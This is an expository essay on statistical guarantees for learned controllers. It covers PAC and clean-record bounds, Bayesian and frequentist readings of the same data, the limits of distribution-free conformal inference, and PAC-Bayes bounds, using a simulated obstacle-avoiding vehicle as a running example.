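# Prior knowledge in statistical guarantees for learned controllers

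## What a guarantee for a learned controller says

A controller is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions, such as how hard to brake or where to close a gripper. Engineers can write the rule by hand, or they can have a computer find one by trying many rules on example situations and keeping what works. A rule found this way is called a learned controller. Because a learned controller that does well on the examples may still do poorly in new situations, researchers attach statistical guarantees to it, such as "with 99% confidence, this vehicle collides in at most 12% of new obstacle fields".

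A guarantee for a learned controller follows from the data and from prior knowledge, which is whatever the people who derive the guarantee assumed before collecting the data. Prior knowledge can be as weak as the belief that tomorrow's obstacle fields come from the same source as today's, or as strong as a complete probabilistic model of the vehicle's environment. Correct prior knowledge can make a guarantee stronger or let a smaller sample support it. If the prior knowledge is wrong, the guarantee may still be true but weaker than it could have been, or it may be false.

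### A vehicle among obstacles

In *PAC-Bayes Control*, Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020) simulated a small ground vehicle that drives at a fixed 2.5 metres per second into a ten-metre square holding 20 to 40 upright cylinders. A depth sensor measures distances of up to five metres along 20 rays spread over 120 degrees ahead. The controller multiplies the reciprocal of each distance by a weight and adds up the results. The sum sets how sharply the vehicle turns, so it turns away more sharply from near obstacles than from far ones. Different weights give different controllers (also called "policies" in the literature), and the researchers used 50 of them as candidates.

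The environment is everything outside the controller that affects how well it performs in one run. For the vehicle, this is the positions and widths of the cylinders; for a drone it could be a pattern of gusts, and for a robot arm the object on the table. Environments come from an environment distribution D, which the engineers do not know. They have a sample of N environments drawn i.i.d., meaning independently and all from D. Each run receives a cost between 0 and 1. The vehicle's cost is 1 if it hits something within 100 time steps (five seconds) and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is the average cost over environments drawn from D. Because the vehicle's cost is always 0 or 1, its expected cost equals its failure rate, which is the probability of a collision in a new environment.

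Because the researchers wrote the simulator, they could check their work in a way that is closed to most engineers: they drew 100,000 further environments and counted collisions. The learning method itself made no use of this. From 1,000 sampled environments it produced an upper bound of 0.121 on the expected cost, at 99% confidence, where the count gave about 0.088. From 100 environments the bound was 0.178 and the count 0.087. (The bound is a PAC-Bayes bound, and it concerns a controller picked at random from a learned weighting of the 50.)

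These figures show the difference between a guarantee's validity and its tightness. A guarantee is valid if it holds as often as stated, and a valid bound is tight if it lies close to the true value. The vehicle drove no better with the tenfold larger sample, so the improvement in the bound came from tightness. Validity is harder to see in an experiment and requires a proof, because a bound that holds once might still fail too often over many repeats.

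### Two probabilities in one sentence

Guarantees of this type have the form "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Written out for a controller π, a bound ε and a permitted error rate δ:

Pr[ expected cost of π ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ

With a cost of 0 or 1, ε bounds the probability that the vehicle collides in the next environment. The outer probability is over the draw of the sample. Suppose a thousand teams each draw their own N environments, apply the same procedure and announce their own ε. With δ = 0.05, the expected number of teams that announce a false bound is at most 50, and no team can tell from its own data whether it is one of them. Such a guarantee is called frequentist because the procedure errs in at most a fraction δ of repeated samples, whatever the true state of the world within the stated assumptions.

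People often confuse the confidence level with the upper bound on the failure rate, and so read "99% confident" as "99% safe". *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying controllers whose inner workings are hidden, separates the two by adding a third number, the highest failure rate that the user will accept. A controller passes if its upper bound is below that limit. Requiring more confidence protects against an unlucky sample, but it raises the bound and doesn't make the vehicle drive any better.

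### Three hundred runs without a collision

The simplest guarantee needs one fixed controller and N fresh environments in which it never fails. If the true failure rate is p, one run goes well with probability 1 − p, and N independent runs all go well with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N

where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A controller with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. Engineers who see a clean record and announce a failure rate below this value will therefore be wrong in at most 5% of repeats.

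For robot trials, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 13.9% after 20 runs without a failure and 5.8% after 50. The same formula gives 0.99% after 300. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the approximation 3/n becomes 4.6, so 300 clean runs give a limit of 1.5%. Published limits also depend on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. For 20 successes in 20 trials, *Physical AI* lists a two-sided lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, which allows a failure rate of up to 16.8%. This is higher than 13.9% because a two-sided interval assigns half of its 5% error probability to the other end.

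The method still works when a few runs end in collisions. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which *CORE-RL* uses, is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability δ, where k is the number of failures observed. At 95% confidence, one collision in 300 runs gives a bound of about 1.6%, and three give about 2.6%.

This derivation doesn't use the number of cylinders, their widths or their spacing. It is distribution-free, meaning valid for every environment distribution. But it requires independent draws, and *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated through shared set-ups, operators or continuous operation. Engineers may learn little more from fifty runs in five rooms than from five runs.

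### Choosing and testing on the same environments

The derivation also assumed that the engineers fixed the controller before the test. Suppose they instead run all 50 candidates in the same 20 environments and keep one that never collides, and that every candidate's true collision rate is 20%. A single candidate completes all 20 runs without a collision with probability 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If the candidates' collisions were independent, at least one of the 50 would do so in 44% of repeats, and the engineers would then announce "below 13.9%" for a vehicle that fails in 20% of environments. Real candidates tend to hit the same awkward cylinders, so the chance of announcing a false bound would be lower than 44%, but it is no longer guaranteed to stay within the advertised 5%.

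If a learner is flexible, its performance on the training fields can overstate its performance on new ones by any amount. A controller that stored the right manoeuvre for each of 300 training fields would have a perfect record on them but might crash on every other field.

Running the final test in fresh environments solves the problem, but the engineers have to collect them. Alternatively, they can account for the choice in the formula. They divide the 5% equally among the 50 candidates, 0.1% each, and after 300 clean runs the bound becomes 1 − 0.001^(1/300), or 2.3% instead of 1.0%. This bound holds for whichever candidate they pick, even if all the candidates fail in the same environments. The shares don't have to be equal, so engineers who expect some candidates to do well can give those a larger share in advance.

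A bound can be only modestly looser when it is computed from the same environments used to choose the weighting. A fixed controller that collided in 88 of 1,000 fresh environments would get a 99% upper bound of about 0.111 on its collision probability. Majumdar and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.121 from the environments on which they had chosen their weighting.

Counting candidates stops working when later candidates depend on the test results of earlier ones. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, using a language model that repeatedly revised a machine-learning pipeline. Each revision had to beat the current version on the same fixed evaluation set. They ran the search 30 times, with 200 rounds per run and up to eight proposals per round. With 2,000 evaluation examples, the rule "accept the best proposal if it gains anything" accepted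 about 13 revisions per run, and 75 of the roughly 390 accepted in total brought no improvement on data the search had not used. Under the worst rule, 20.7% of accepted revisions were false improvements. The researchers' own procedure, which shows the search only whether each revision was accepted and divides the error budget over every possible history of these decisions, accepted no false improvements.

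Despite the reuse, simple best-of-eight selection improved the pipeline by about 7 percentage points, and the reused set overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. The final score was nearly right, but the claims about single revisions were unreliable. That may be fine for someone who wants a good pipeline, but not for someone who has to certify one particular change.

### A certificate for a controller taken as given

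Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the selection problem by starting from a finished controller and assuming nothing about its training. Reinforcement learning finds a controller by trial and error, using rewards. Multi-task reinforcement learning seeks one controller that can handle many tasks, where each task is a whole environment with its own physics and goals.

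Their setting adds randomness within each environment. In the obstacle example, the environment fully determines the outcome of a run, so one run per environment is enough. If wheels slip at random, one run is not enough to measure how good the controller is even in that one environment. The certificate accounts for both this randomness and the random choice of environment.

1. Draw n tasks and run the controller m times in each.
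2. For each task, compute a lower bound on the controller's average performance there, wrong with probability at most β. For success or failure this is Clopper–Pearson again.
3. Fix a required performance B, say success in 95% of runs, and count the tasks whose lower bound falls short of it.
4. Solve an equation in n, β, δ and this count for ε. With confidence 1 − δ, the controller's average performance reaches B in at least a fraction 1 − ε of new tasks.

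With many tasks, a few of the bounds from step 2 will probably be wrong. The theorem requires only that enough of them hold, and δ includes the probability that too few do.

The experiments used δ = 0.01 and β = 0.0001. With these values, if 200 tasks all pass, the equation gives an ε of about 7%. If the engineers could observe the controller's true average in each task, the zero-failure formula would give 2.3%. The gap exists because they have to estimate performance from runs. A smaller β can shrink the gap, but each task then needs more runs to pass.

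A guarantee about a single future run can use only one run per sampled task. Schnitzer and colleagues explain that runs in the same task share that task's peculiarities, so they are not independent draws from the whole distribution. For this guarantee, 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each therefore provide 200 trials, not 200,000.

The researchers tested the certificate on a grid world with two slippery bridges, two simulated walking bodies of varying mass and size, and a navigation problem with written instructions. They compared the certified level with the level measured over ten million runs per environment. The certified level was below the measured one in every case, and close to it where safety was high. This is good evidence of how tight the certificate is, but it doesn't test the i.i.d. assumption, which held by construction. The researchers leave deployment under a different distribution,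 such as the move from simulation to real hardware, to future work.

An earlier method by some of the same researchers relies on prior knowledge of a finite structure. It is given which states can follow which and learns only the probabilities. On the grid world, its bounds were looser than the new ones from the same data, and looser still on a larger grid, because it has to divide its error budget among all the transitions. The prior knowledge was correct, but it did not make up for the effect of dividing the error budget.

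### The same 300 runs, read two ways

Every statement so far has been about the error rate of a procedure. Engineers who have observed 300 runs without a failure may instead want the probability that this vehicle's failure rate is below 1%. The frequentist calculation cannot provide this probability, because it treats the failure rate as a fixed unknown number and assigns probability only to the sample.

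A Bayesian calculation can give the probability that the failure rate lies below a given value. It starts from a Bayesian prior, a probability distribution that expresses belief about an unknown quantity before the data are seen, and updates it with the data. A uniform prior treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. With this prior, the probability that the failure rate lies below x after N clean runs is 1 − (1 − x)^(N+1). For N = 300, this reaches 95% at x = 0.990%, compared with the frequentist bound of 0.994%. The probability that the next run fails is 1 in 302.

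*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robots, uses the same uniform prior to compare two controllers on a pancake task. The first succeeded in 15 of 18 trials and the second in 11 of 17, which gives a probability of about 89% that the first is really better. A frequentist analysis would not assign a probability to that claim.

The near-agreement at 300 runs depends on the prior. If the engineers start with a more optimistic belief, equivalent to adding 1,000 imaginary clean runs to the uniform prior, the 95% point drops to 0.23%. If that belief is sound, they get a bound four times tighter without any more runs. But if the vehicle really fails in 0.5% of environments, it will still complete 300 clean runs in 22% of repeats, and each time the engineers will assign 95% probability to the false claim that the failure rate is at most 0.23%. Statisticians call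 this misspecification, meaning that the true system or distribution is not as the prior or model assumes. The arithmetic is correct, and the clean runs don't reveal the error.

Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, compare the two readings for prediction intervals. An interval is valid in the frequentist sense if, for every distribution in the class considered, it contains the next observation with at least the stated probability, taken over both the sample and the next observation. The Bayesian probability treats the observed data as fixed and assumes the model and the prior. Critics object that Bayesian intervals can cover too little or too much when the model is wrong, and that strong priors make this worse. But some problems, such as official statistics for small areas, have so few observations that analysts can hardly do without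 outside information.

Deliu and Liseo favour combining Bayesian methods with conformal prediction, which turns almost any prediction method into intervals with a frequentist guarantee. The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. If the underlying method is Bayesian, a good prior makes the intervals shorter and a bad one makes them longer, but the coverage holds either way. Here, the mistaken belief that falsified the claim about the vehicle would only make the intervals longer. The effect of a wrong prior therefore depends heavily on how the argument uses it, as well as on how wrong it is.

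### Where prior knowledge enters

Some prior knowledge never appears in a formula. The 50 obstacle controllers all steer by weighted reciprocals of distance, with mirrored weights on the left and right. This shared form is an inductive bias, which is anything that makes a learning method prefer some solutions to others before it sees data. If the obstacle fields required a different kind of rule, all 50 candidates would collide often, and a valid bound would correctly be high.

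Elsewhere prior knowledge enters the guarantee or the controller explicitly, and the vehicle offers an example of each case.

- Engineers can weight the candidate controllers before seeing data, for instance in favour of gentle turns. In a PAC-Bayes bound this weighting is the reference distribution. The literature calls it a "prior", although, as Majumdar and colleagues note, it need not be true in any Bayesian sense. A poor weighting loosens the bound, which still holds.
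- They can use a model in the evaluation, such as a simulator that adds thousands of cheap runs to a few real ones. If the simulator is inaccurate, the outcome depends on whether the real runs correct for it.
- They can assume a form for the environment distribution, perhaps that cylinder widths follow a certain family of curves, or that next year's obstacle fields differ from this year's by no more than a stated amount. A bound that relies on this can be false if the assumption is.
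- They can assume structure in the system, for example that moving a cylinder by a centimetre changes the vehicle's closest approach by at most some fixed distance. Too small a distance endangers validity, and too large a one costs tightness.
- They can hold a belief about the failure rate itself, as in the Bayesian calculation above.
- The controller's own calculations can contain a prior, say a probability that something stands behind the nearest cylinder. If that probability is wrong the vehicle drives worse, and a test in fresh environments will still measure the driving correctly. A guarantee that takes the controller's own probabilities at face value has no such protection.

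## What distribution-free guarantees assume and cannot deliver

After 300 runs without a failure, engineers can put a 95% upper confidence limit of 1% on the vehicle's failure rate, whatever distribution the obstacle fields come from. One argument for making every guarantee distribution-free in this way is that a guarantee should hold in every world compatible with what the engineers know, and they rarely know the distribution of environments the vehicle will meet.

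### Weighing the argument

The argument has force because a guarantee can rest on a wrong assumption without any sign of the problem. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, points out that classical methods can bound the error in estimating a function if the function is smooth or belongs to a parametric family, such as straight lines, but that the reported results are invalid if the assumption fails. For someone who certifies vehicles, a bound that is too low is also worse than one that is too high, because it can lead to collisions rather than unnecessary testing.

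Engineers can use everything they know if a guarantee only has to hold in worlds compatible with that knowledge. If they know that no cylinder is wider than one metre, they can ignore worlds with wider cylinders, but a distribution-free guarantee has to cover those worlds too. Sometimes covering them makes almost no difference. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that, for one well-behaved class of distributions, conformal intervals with enough data become about as short as the best intervals that someone who knew the distribution could build. For other questions, the additional worlds rule out any useful guarantee.

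Engineers rarely know the distribution exactly, but they usually know something about it. Cylinder widths have physical limits, and two fields that differ by a millimetre will usually give the same result. Not knowing the exact distribution therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that a guarantee should not depend on anything the engineers don't know. It is harder to decide whether a guarantee should depend on something they strongly believe. A smoothness condition that held in every earlier project is more than a guess but less than knowledge, and people who disagree about distribution-free guarantees often disagree about whether to rely on such a condition.

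### Assumptions that remain

Distribution-free guarantees still require i.i.d. or exchangeable data sampled from the environment where the controller will be used. Guarantees on average cost also require an upper bound on the cost.

Engineers can partly check the first requirement. If collisions cluster among the later runs far more than in random reorderings of the same results, the runs are probably not exchangeable. But passing this check is only weak evidence that they are exchangeable. Suppose the organiser of a test tosses a coin to choose one of two warehouses and then holds all 300 runs there. The vehicle never fails in one warehouse and fails in 20% of runs in the other, so its failure rate across both is 10%. Half the time, the engineers see 300 runs without a failure and announce an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. The runs within the chosen warehouse are independent, so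 no analysis of the results could reveal the problem.

The example also shows how exchangeability differs from independence. All 300 runs share the result of one coin toss, so they are not independent draws from the mixture of warehouses, but they are exchangeable because every ordering of them is equally likely. If the next run takes place in the same warehouse, it is exchangeable with the earlier ones, and a conformal interval for its outcome keeps its coverage. That coverage is not guaranteed for a run in a different warehouse.

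No test on past data can show that a controller will face the same distribution in use that its sample came from. Engineers need outside knowledge here, even if it is only a limit on how much the distribution may change. The assumed upper limit on the loss is easy to justify for collisions, because engineers define the loss as 0 or 1. It is harder to justify for repair bills, because the largest bill in a sample may not be the largest possible.

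### One failure in a million

Even when all these assumptions hold, some guarantees need more data than anyone can collect. Engineers who want to certify a failure rate of 10^−6 at 95% confidence, from runs without a failure, need the smallest N for which

(1 − 10^−6)^N ≤ 0.05

This gives N ≈ 3.0 million. At five seconds per run, the test takes 173 days of uninterrupted driving. If the vehicle collides once during the test, the required number of runs rises to about 4.7 million.

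A better analysis of the counts would not reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a procedure certifies a failure rate below 10^−6 after 300,000 runs without a failure. A vehicle that fails on average twice per million runs would pass 55% of the time, but a procedure valid at 95% confidence may pass it at most 5% of the time.

The test also often fails vehicles that meet the target. A vehicle with half the permitted failure rate would complete 3 million runs without a collision only 22% of the time. To pass with 95% probability, it needs a true rate of about 1.7 × 10^−8, nearly 60 times lower than the rate the engineers want to certify. Anyone who claims 10^−6 from a few thousand runs is therefore relying on something besides the counts, such as a simulator or an assumption about how near misses relate to collisions.

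### Costs without an upper limit

Suppose the engineers care about the average repair cost per run instead of the collision rate. R. R. Bahadur and Leonard Savage showed in 1956 that without restrictions on the distribution, no procedure can give a valid and finite confidence interval for a mean. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (Medarametla and Candès, 2021) gives a short proof, which applies to the vehicle as follows.

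The engineers observe 300 runs without damage and report with 95% confidence that the average repair cost lies between 0 and 10 euros. But if an accident happens in 0.23% of runs and costs 8,700 euros, the average is 20 euros. About half of all sets of 300 runs would still contain no accident, and the engineers would report the same false interval each time. Their interval would therefore be wrong at least 50% of the time, rather than at most 5%. Widening it to 0 to 1,000 euros doesn't help, since an accident that costs 870,000 euros would bring the average to 2,000. Any finite interval can fail this way, because an accident rare enough to be missing from the sample can still move the mean by any amount if it costs enough.

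An upper limit on the cost rules out rare accidents that are arbitrarily expensive. If no repair can cost more than the vehicle's price of 5,000 euros, then 300 clean runs limit the probability of damage to 1% and the average cost to 50 euros. The limit of 5,000 euros is prior knowledge. If the engineers forgot that a crash can also damage the warehouse, their bound on the cost may be false.

One can also estimate the median, the cost that half of the runs stay at or below. With 20 runs, the interval from the sixth-lowest to the fifteenth-lowest cost contains the median with at least 95% probability. The interval lies above the median only if fewer than six costs are at or below the median. Each cost has at least an even chance of being at or below it, so this is no more likely than getting fewer than six heads in 20 fair coin tosses, which happens 2.1% of the time. The same bound holds at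 the other end. Extreme costs can't distort the interval because its endpoints are chosen by rank. But the median is a poor measure of safety because the median repair cost is zero whenever fewer than half of the runs cause damage, however severe the accidents are.

### A guarantee for this obstacle field

A guarantee that holds on average can fail for a particular group. Barber, Candès and their co-authors describe a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but might never be right for patients under 25. Suppose the engineers predict an interval for the vehicle's closest approach to a cylinder, and 5% of obstacle fields contain a very narrow gap. Their intervals could be wrong in all of those fields and still be right in 95% of fields overall.

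Statisticians distinguish two properties here. Let X be the description of a field before the run, Y the outcome, C(X) the predicted interval, and δ the permitted error rate.

- Marginal coverage: Pr[ Y lies in C(X) ] ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution.
- Conditional coverage: Pr[ Y lies in C(x) | X = x ] ≥ 1 − δ for every distribution and almost every x.

Conformal prediction achieves marginal coverage, but Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no distribution-free method can achieve conditional coverage in any useful form. If the description X is continuous, so that each exact value has probability zero, every method with distribution-free conditional coverage produces intervals of infinite expected length. Lee and Ren (2025) explain the intuition in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. A continuous description almost never repeats, so no earlier run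 took place in a field with the same description as the current one.

1. Pick a field x and any outcome y, however absurd. Change the world only in fields almost identical to x, and make these so rare that the sample almost certainly contains none of them. In these fields the outcome is now always y.
2. The engineers see the same data as before, so they compute the same interval.
3. Conditional coverage in the changed world requires the interval at x to contain y with probability of about 1 − δ.
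4. Since y could be any number, the interval has to contain every number with that probability. Its expected length is the integral of these probabilities over all numbers, which is infinite.

If the outcome has a limited range, the intervals are finite but still useless. For a distance between 0 and 5 metres, the same reasoning gives an average length of at least about 4.75 metres at 95% coverage. A smoothness condition can rule out the changed world, because it forbids such a jump between nearly identical fields. It also helps if the vehicle only ever drives in five rooms, because the engineers can then test it many times in each.

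Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker demand would be achievable: coverage only within groups of environments that make up at least some minimum share of the population, say 10%. An easy way to get 95% coverage in every such group is to build intervals with 99.5% marginal coverage. These miss in at most 0.5% of all environments, so even if every miss falls in one group of 10%, the miss rate there is at most 5%.

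The researchers proved that, when the description is continuous, no distribution-free method can do essentially better than this. If outcomes follow a bell curve of constant width, the intervals have to be 43% longer than ordinary 95% intervals, or 78% longer if the guarantee must hold for groups as small as 1%. They have to be this long because the guarantee covers every group, however strange. No two fields share a description, so a group can be defined by listing individual fields, such as those with the most extreme outcomes. The intervals therefore have to cover 95% of even the most extreme tenth of outcomes.

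### The collision probability of one field

If the wheels slip at random, each field has its own collision probability. The engineers might want an interval that contains this probability for 95% of new fields on average. This is only marginal coverage, so one might expect the intervals to become short with enough data.

Barber proved that they don't. For continuous descriptions, the average length of any distribution-free interval has a lower bound that doesn't depend on the number of runs. When every field has the same collision probability p, with p at most one half, the bound is 1 − δ/(2p) if p is larger than δ, and p/(2δ) otherwise. At 95% coverage this gives:

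| Collision probability in every field | Smallest possible average length |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.75 |
| 1% | 0.10 |

By comparison, 100,000 runs are enough to estimate an average collision rate of 10% across all fields to within about 0.2 percentage points, but they provide almost no information about the probability of a collision in a particular field.

The proof compares worlds that produce the same data. In one world, every field has a collision probability of 10%. In another, the vehicle always collides in 10% of the fields and never in the rest, and the two kinds of field are so finely mixed that no pattern is visible. Since each field appears only once in the sample, the engineers can't tell these worlds apart. In the second world, each field's true probability is either 0 or 1, so the interval has to contain the correct value for 95% of fields. The interval also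 has to allow for worlds in which the probabilities take other values that average 10%.

The proof of Barber's limit depends on having only one run per field. Engineers who can make many runs per field, as Schnitzer and colleagues did with their tasks, can avoid the limit without assuming anything stronger about the distribution.

The limit also applies only to outcomes of 0 or 1. Barber notes that it doesn't carry over directly to other bounded outcomes. For unbounded outcomes, intervals for a conditional mean have infinite expected length. Switching to the median, which helped with repair costs, doesn't help here. Medarametla and Candès proved that, for continuous descriptions, an interval that contains the median outcome for a new field's description with 95% probability also contains the next outcome with at least 95% probability. Such an interval therefore can't be much shorter than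 a prediction interval.

Assumptions about the collision probability can make it possible to learn, and stronger assumptions allow faster learning. If the probability follows the assumed parametric formula, four times as much data typically halves the error of the estimate. If engineers assume only that the probability changes at a limited rate as the field changes, the error of a standard method that averages over similar fields shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where d is the number of features describing the field. Halving that error takes eight times as much data with one feature, and about 4 million times as much (2^22) with the vehicle's 20 distance readings. If either assumption is false, an interval that relies on it can miss the true probability.

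### Certifying a controller that will be retrained

A certificate covers only the controller the engineers tested. But manufacturers retrain controllers when new data arrive, and they might prefer to certify the training procedure once. Luo and Barber (2024) show in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that this is much harder. Certifying the procedure concerns the average failure rate of the controllers it produces when it trains on n fresh environments, while certifying one trained controller concerns only that controller's failure rate.

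For one controller, 29 fresh fields without a collision are enough to certify a failure rate below 10% at 95% confidence. For the procedure, Luo and Barber studied tests that may run it as often as they like, on real, resampled or invented data, but may not use knowledge of its code. Cross-validation, which trains repeatedly on overlapping parts of one data set, is an example. Let N be the total number of environments, R the procedure's true average failure rate and τ the rate to certify. If a test wrongly certifies a bad procedure with probability at most δ, then it certifies a good one with probability at most about

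δ × ((1 − R) / (1 − τ))^(N/n)

when the worst possible controller always fails. Suppose the procedure produces perfect controllers every time, each from 1,000 environments, and the engineers want to certify 10%. If they have only 1,000 environments, they succeed at most 5.6% of the time, which is hardly more often than a valid test may certify a bad procedure. With 10,000 they succeed at most 14% of the time.

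A simple method nearly reaches this limit. The engineers divide their environments into 29 batches of 1,001. For each batch, they train a controller on 1,000 environments and test it on the remaining one. If none of the 29 controllers fails, they certify the training procedure. This uses the same clean-record formula, but each trial now includes a complete training run. The engineers therefore need 29,029 environments to certify the procedure, compared with 29 to certify one finished controller.

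Cleverer tests don't help. Suppose a procedure produces a perfect controller unless its training set contains one of a few peculiar fields, in which case the controller always crashes. If one field in 9,500 is peculiar, a training set of 1,000 includes at least one in 10% of cases, so the procedure's average failure rate is 10%. But a team that has only 1,000 fields has a 90% chance of having no peculiar ones, and then every controller it trains will look perfect, however it resamples its data.

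Luo and Barber also considered stability, the assumption that leaving one environment out of the training set changes the controller's performance only slightly. Moderate stability leaves the limit unchanged. The limit disappears only if stability is so strong that all the retrained controllers perform almost equally well, in which case the engineers can test just one of them. The result is worse for unbounded costs, where no valid test can certify a good procedure more often than it is allowed to certify a bad one.

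Manufacturers who retrain a controller need to test it again in fresh environments each time, unless they can analyse the training procedure mathematically. The extra testing is often practical. To be 95% confident that the certificates for ten successive releases are all true, they can allow each certificate an error probability of 0.5%. Certifying a failure rate below 10% then takes 51 runs without a failure per release.

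### The no-free-lunch theorem

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, as proof that learning without assumptions is impossible. The theorem is more specific than that. A simple version concerns a finite set of inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a learner that sees the labels of some of them:

Averaged over all possible labellings, with equal weight on each, every learning method mislabels half of the inputs it has not seen.

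The proof is by counting. Any given unseen input has the label 1 in half of the labellings that agree with the labels seen so far, and 0 in the other half, so either prediction is wrong in half of them. For the vehicle, the label could be the side on which it can safely pass the first cylinder.

Averaged over all labellings, any method's error rate on unseen inputs is one half, so for every method there is at least one labelling on which it gets at least half of them wrong. If the method has seen no more than half of the inputs, it mislabels at least a quarter of all inputs under that labelling. Another method that assumed this labelling from the start would make no mistakes.

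Weighting all labellings equally is a strong assumption. It means that the fields seen so far carry no information about any other field. Even if the vehicle can pass safely on the left in one field, left and right are equally likely to be safe in a field that differs by a millimetre. Real obstacle fields are not like this, so the theorem doesn't show that all methods are equally good in practice.

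The theorem also concerns finding a good controller, not certifying one. If the labels were arbitrary, a trained vehicle would choose the wrong side in about half of new fields, but a test in fresh fields would still give a valid upper bound on its error rate, very probably above 50%.

Some guarantees about learning also hold without assumptions about the distribution, provided they compare the chosen controller only with the other candidates. With 50 candidates and 1,000 sampled fields, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far averages stray from their expected values, puts all 50 observed collision rates within 6.2 percentage points of the true ones at 95% confidence. The candidate with the fewest collisions is therefore at most about 12 points worse than the best of the 50. How well the best one performs depends on how well the candidates' inductive bias suits the environments.

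### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

Conditional coverage failed because it had to hold for every possible group. Engineers can get useful intervals if they choose a limited set of groups before seeing the data. The simplest way is to divide the fields into bins, for example by number of cylinders, and apply conformal prediction separately in each. A bin needs at least 19 runs to give a finite interval at 95% coverage.

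Failure rates are also harder to bound in small bins. If the engineers spread 300 clean runs evenly over ten bins, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% in each bin, compared with 1% for all fields together. For all ten limits to hold at once, each must rise to about 16%. With 100 bins of three runs each, the limit for a single bin is 63%.

The groups can also overlap. Barber and colleagues built a method that guarantees coverage in every sufficiently common group from a given collection, such as all sets of fields within some distance of a central one. It gives each field the widest interval that any of its groups requires. How well this works depends on the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points for which the groups can pick out every subset. If the VC dimension is small compared with the amount of data, the intervals are nearly as short as the best of the same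 form. If the groups can pick out any subset of almost any 2n + 2 points, where n is the sample size, the method can do no better than the trivial solution.

A newer approach allows coverage to fail in some groups but limits how often and by how much. Lee and Ren average the error rate over the neighbourhood of each environment, or with other weights that the user chooses, and control the L^k norm of these local error rates. For k = 2, this is the square root of their average square, so large local errors count for more than in an ordinary average. If the L^2 norm is at most 0.1, the probability of a local error rate above 30% is at most (0.1/0.3)², or about 11%, whereas an ordinary average of 0.1 would allow about 33%.

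This guarantee is distribution-free and exact for finite samples. Lee and Ren tested the method in simulations and on measurements of abalone, a shellfish, and it closely met its target. Where standard conformal prediction already worked well across all inputs, the new intervals were about as long as the standard ones. Other methods give guarantees that are harder to interpret. For example, Hore and Barber (2023) add random noise to the description of the new case and guarantee coverage given the noisy version. Lee and Ren consider this hard to interpret as a statement about the case itself.

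All of these methods require the user to choose how to group environments. If engineers group fields by the number of cylinders when the main danger is glare on the depth sensor, the guarantee for each bin still holds, but it does not ensure the vehicle's safety in bright sunlight, because every bin mixes bright fields with dark ones.

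## Priors that weight the candidate controllers

Engineers can use prior knowledge to choose groups of obstacle fields in advance without invalidating their guarantee, because a poor choice only makes the guarantee less useful. They can do the same with the candidate controllers, by giving larger shares of the permitted error rate to those they expect to do well. This doesn't work for a neural network whose weights can take any value, because there are infinitely many candidates and almost all of them would get a share of zero.

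PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the problem by applying to a probability distribution over controllers rather than a single controller. The engineers choose the distribution, the vehicle draws a controller from it at random before each run, and the bound limits the average cost. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) describes such bounds as a generalisation of dividing the error rate among the candidates.

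### Environments as data points

PAC-Bayes bounds come from supervised learning, in which a computer learns from examples to predict labels, such as the names of objects in photographs. David McAllester published early versions in the late 1990s. Majumdar and colleagues carried them over to robots by showing that learning a controller has the same mathematical form:

| Supervised learning | Control |
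| --- | --- |
| Input, such as a photograph | Environment |
| Predictor | Controller, run in that environment |
| Predicted label | Path that the vehicle takes |
| Loss | Cost of the run |

This reduction treats a whole run as one data point. The vehicle's successive positions depend heavily on each other, but the theorem only requires the environments to be independent. The vehicle's motion and sensor can be of any complexity, since the engineers only have to be able to run any candidate in each sampled environment and record the cost. They can use a simulator or, for tasks such as grasping where a failure does little harm, the robot itself.

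Other researchers use the individual steps of a controller's experience as data. These steps are not independent, so *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that includes the mixing time, which is roughly how long the system's earlier state continues to affect its later states. The bound for whole runs doesn't need the mixing time.

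### The bound

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a reference distribution P₀ over the controllers.
2. Draw N environments i.i.d. from the environment distribution.
3. Run the candidates in these environments and choose a learned distribution P, using the results in any way.
4. Compute the bound.

With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the environments, the following holds for every P at once:

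expected cost of P ≤ training cost of P + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + log(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

The training cost is the average cost in the N sampled environments when the vehicle draws its controllers from P. The logarithms are natural. KL(P‖P₀) is the KL divergence, which measures how far P lies from P₀. For a finite set of controllers it is

KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(π) log( P(π) / P₀(π) )

where the sum runs over all controllers π. It is zero if the two distributions are equal, and infinite if P gives weight to a controller to which P₀ gives none.

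Because the bound holds for every P at once, the engineers can try ten learning algorithms on the same environments and keep the result with the lowest bound. The bound needs no correction for the number of algorithms tried, as long as P₀ stays the same.

Researchers call P₀ the "prior" and P the "posterior". In Bayesian statistics, the posterior follows from the prior and a probability model of the data. *Deep Exploration with PAC-Bayes* (Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues, 2024) notes that PAC-Bayes theory does not require this link and uses the prior only as a reference for the claim about new data.

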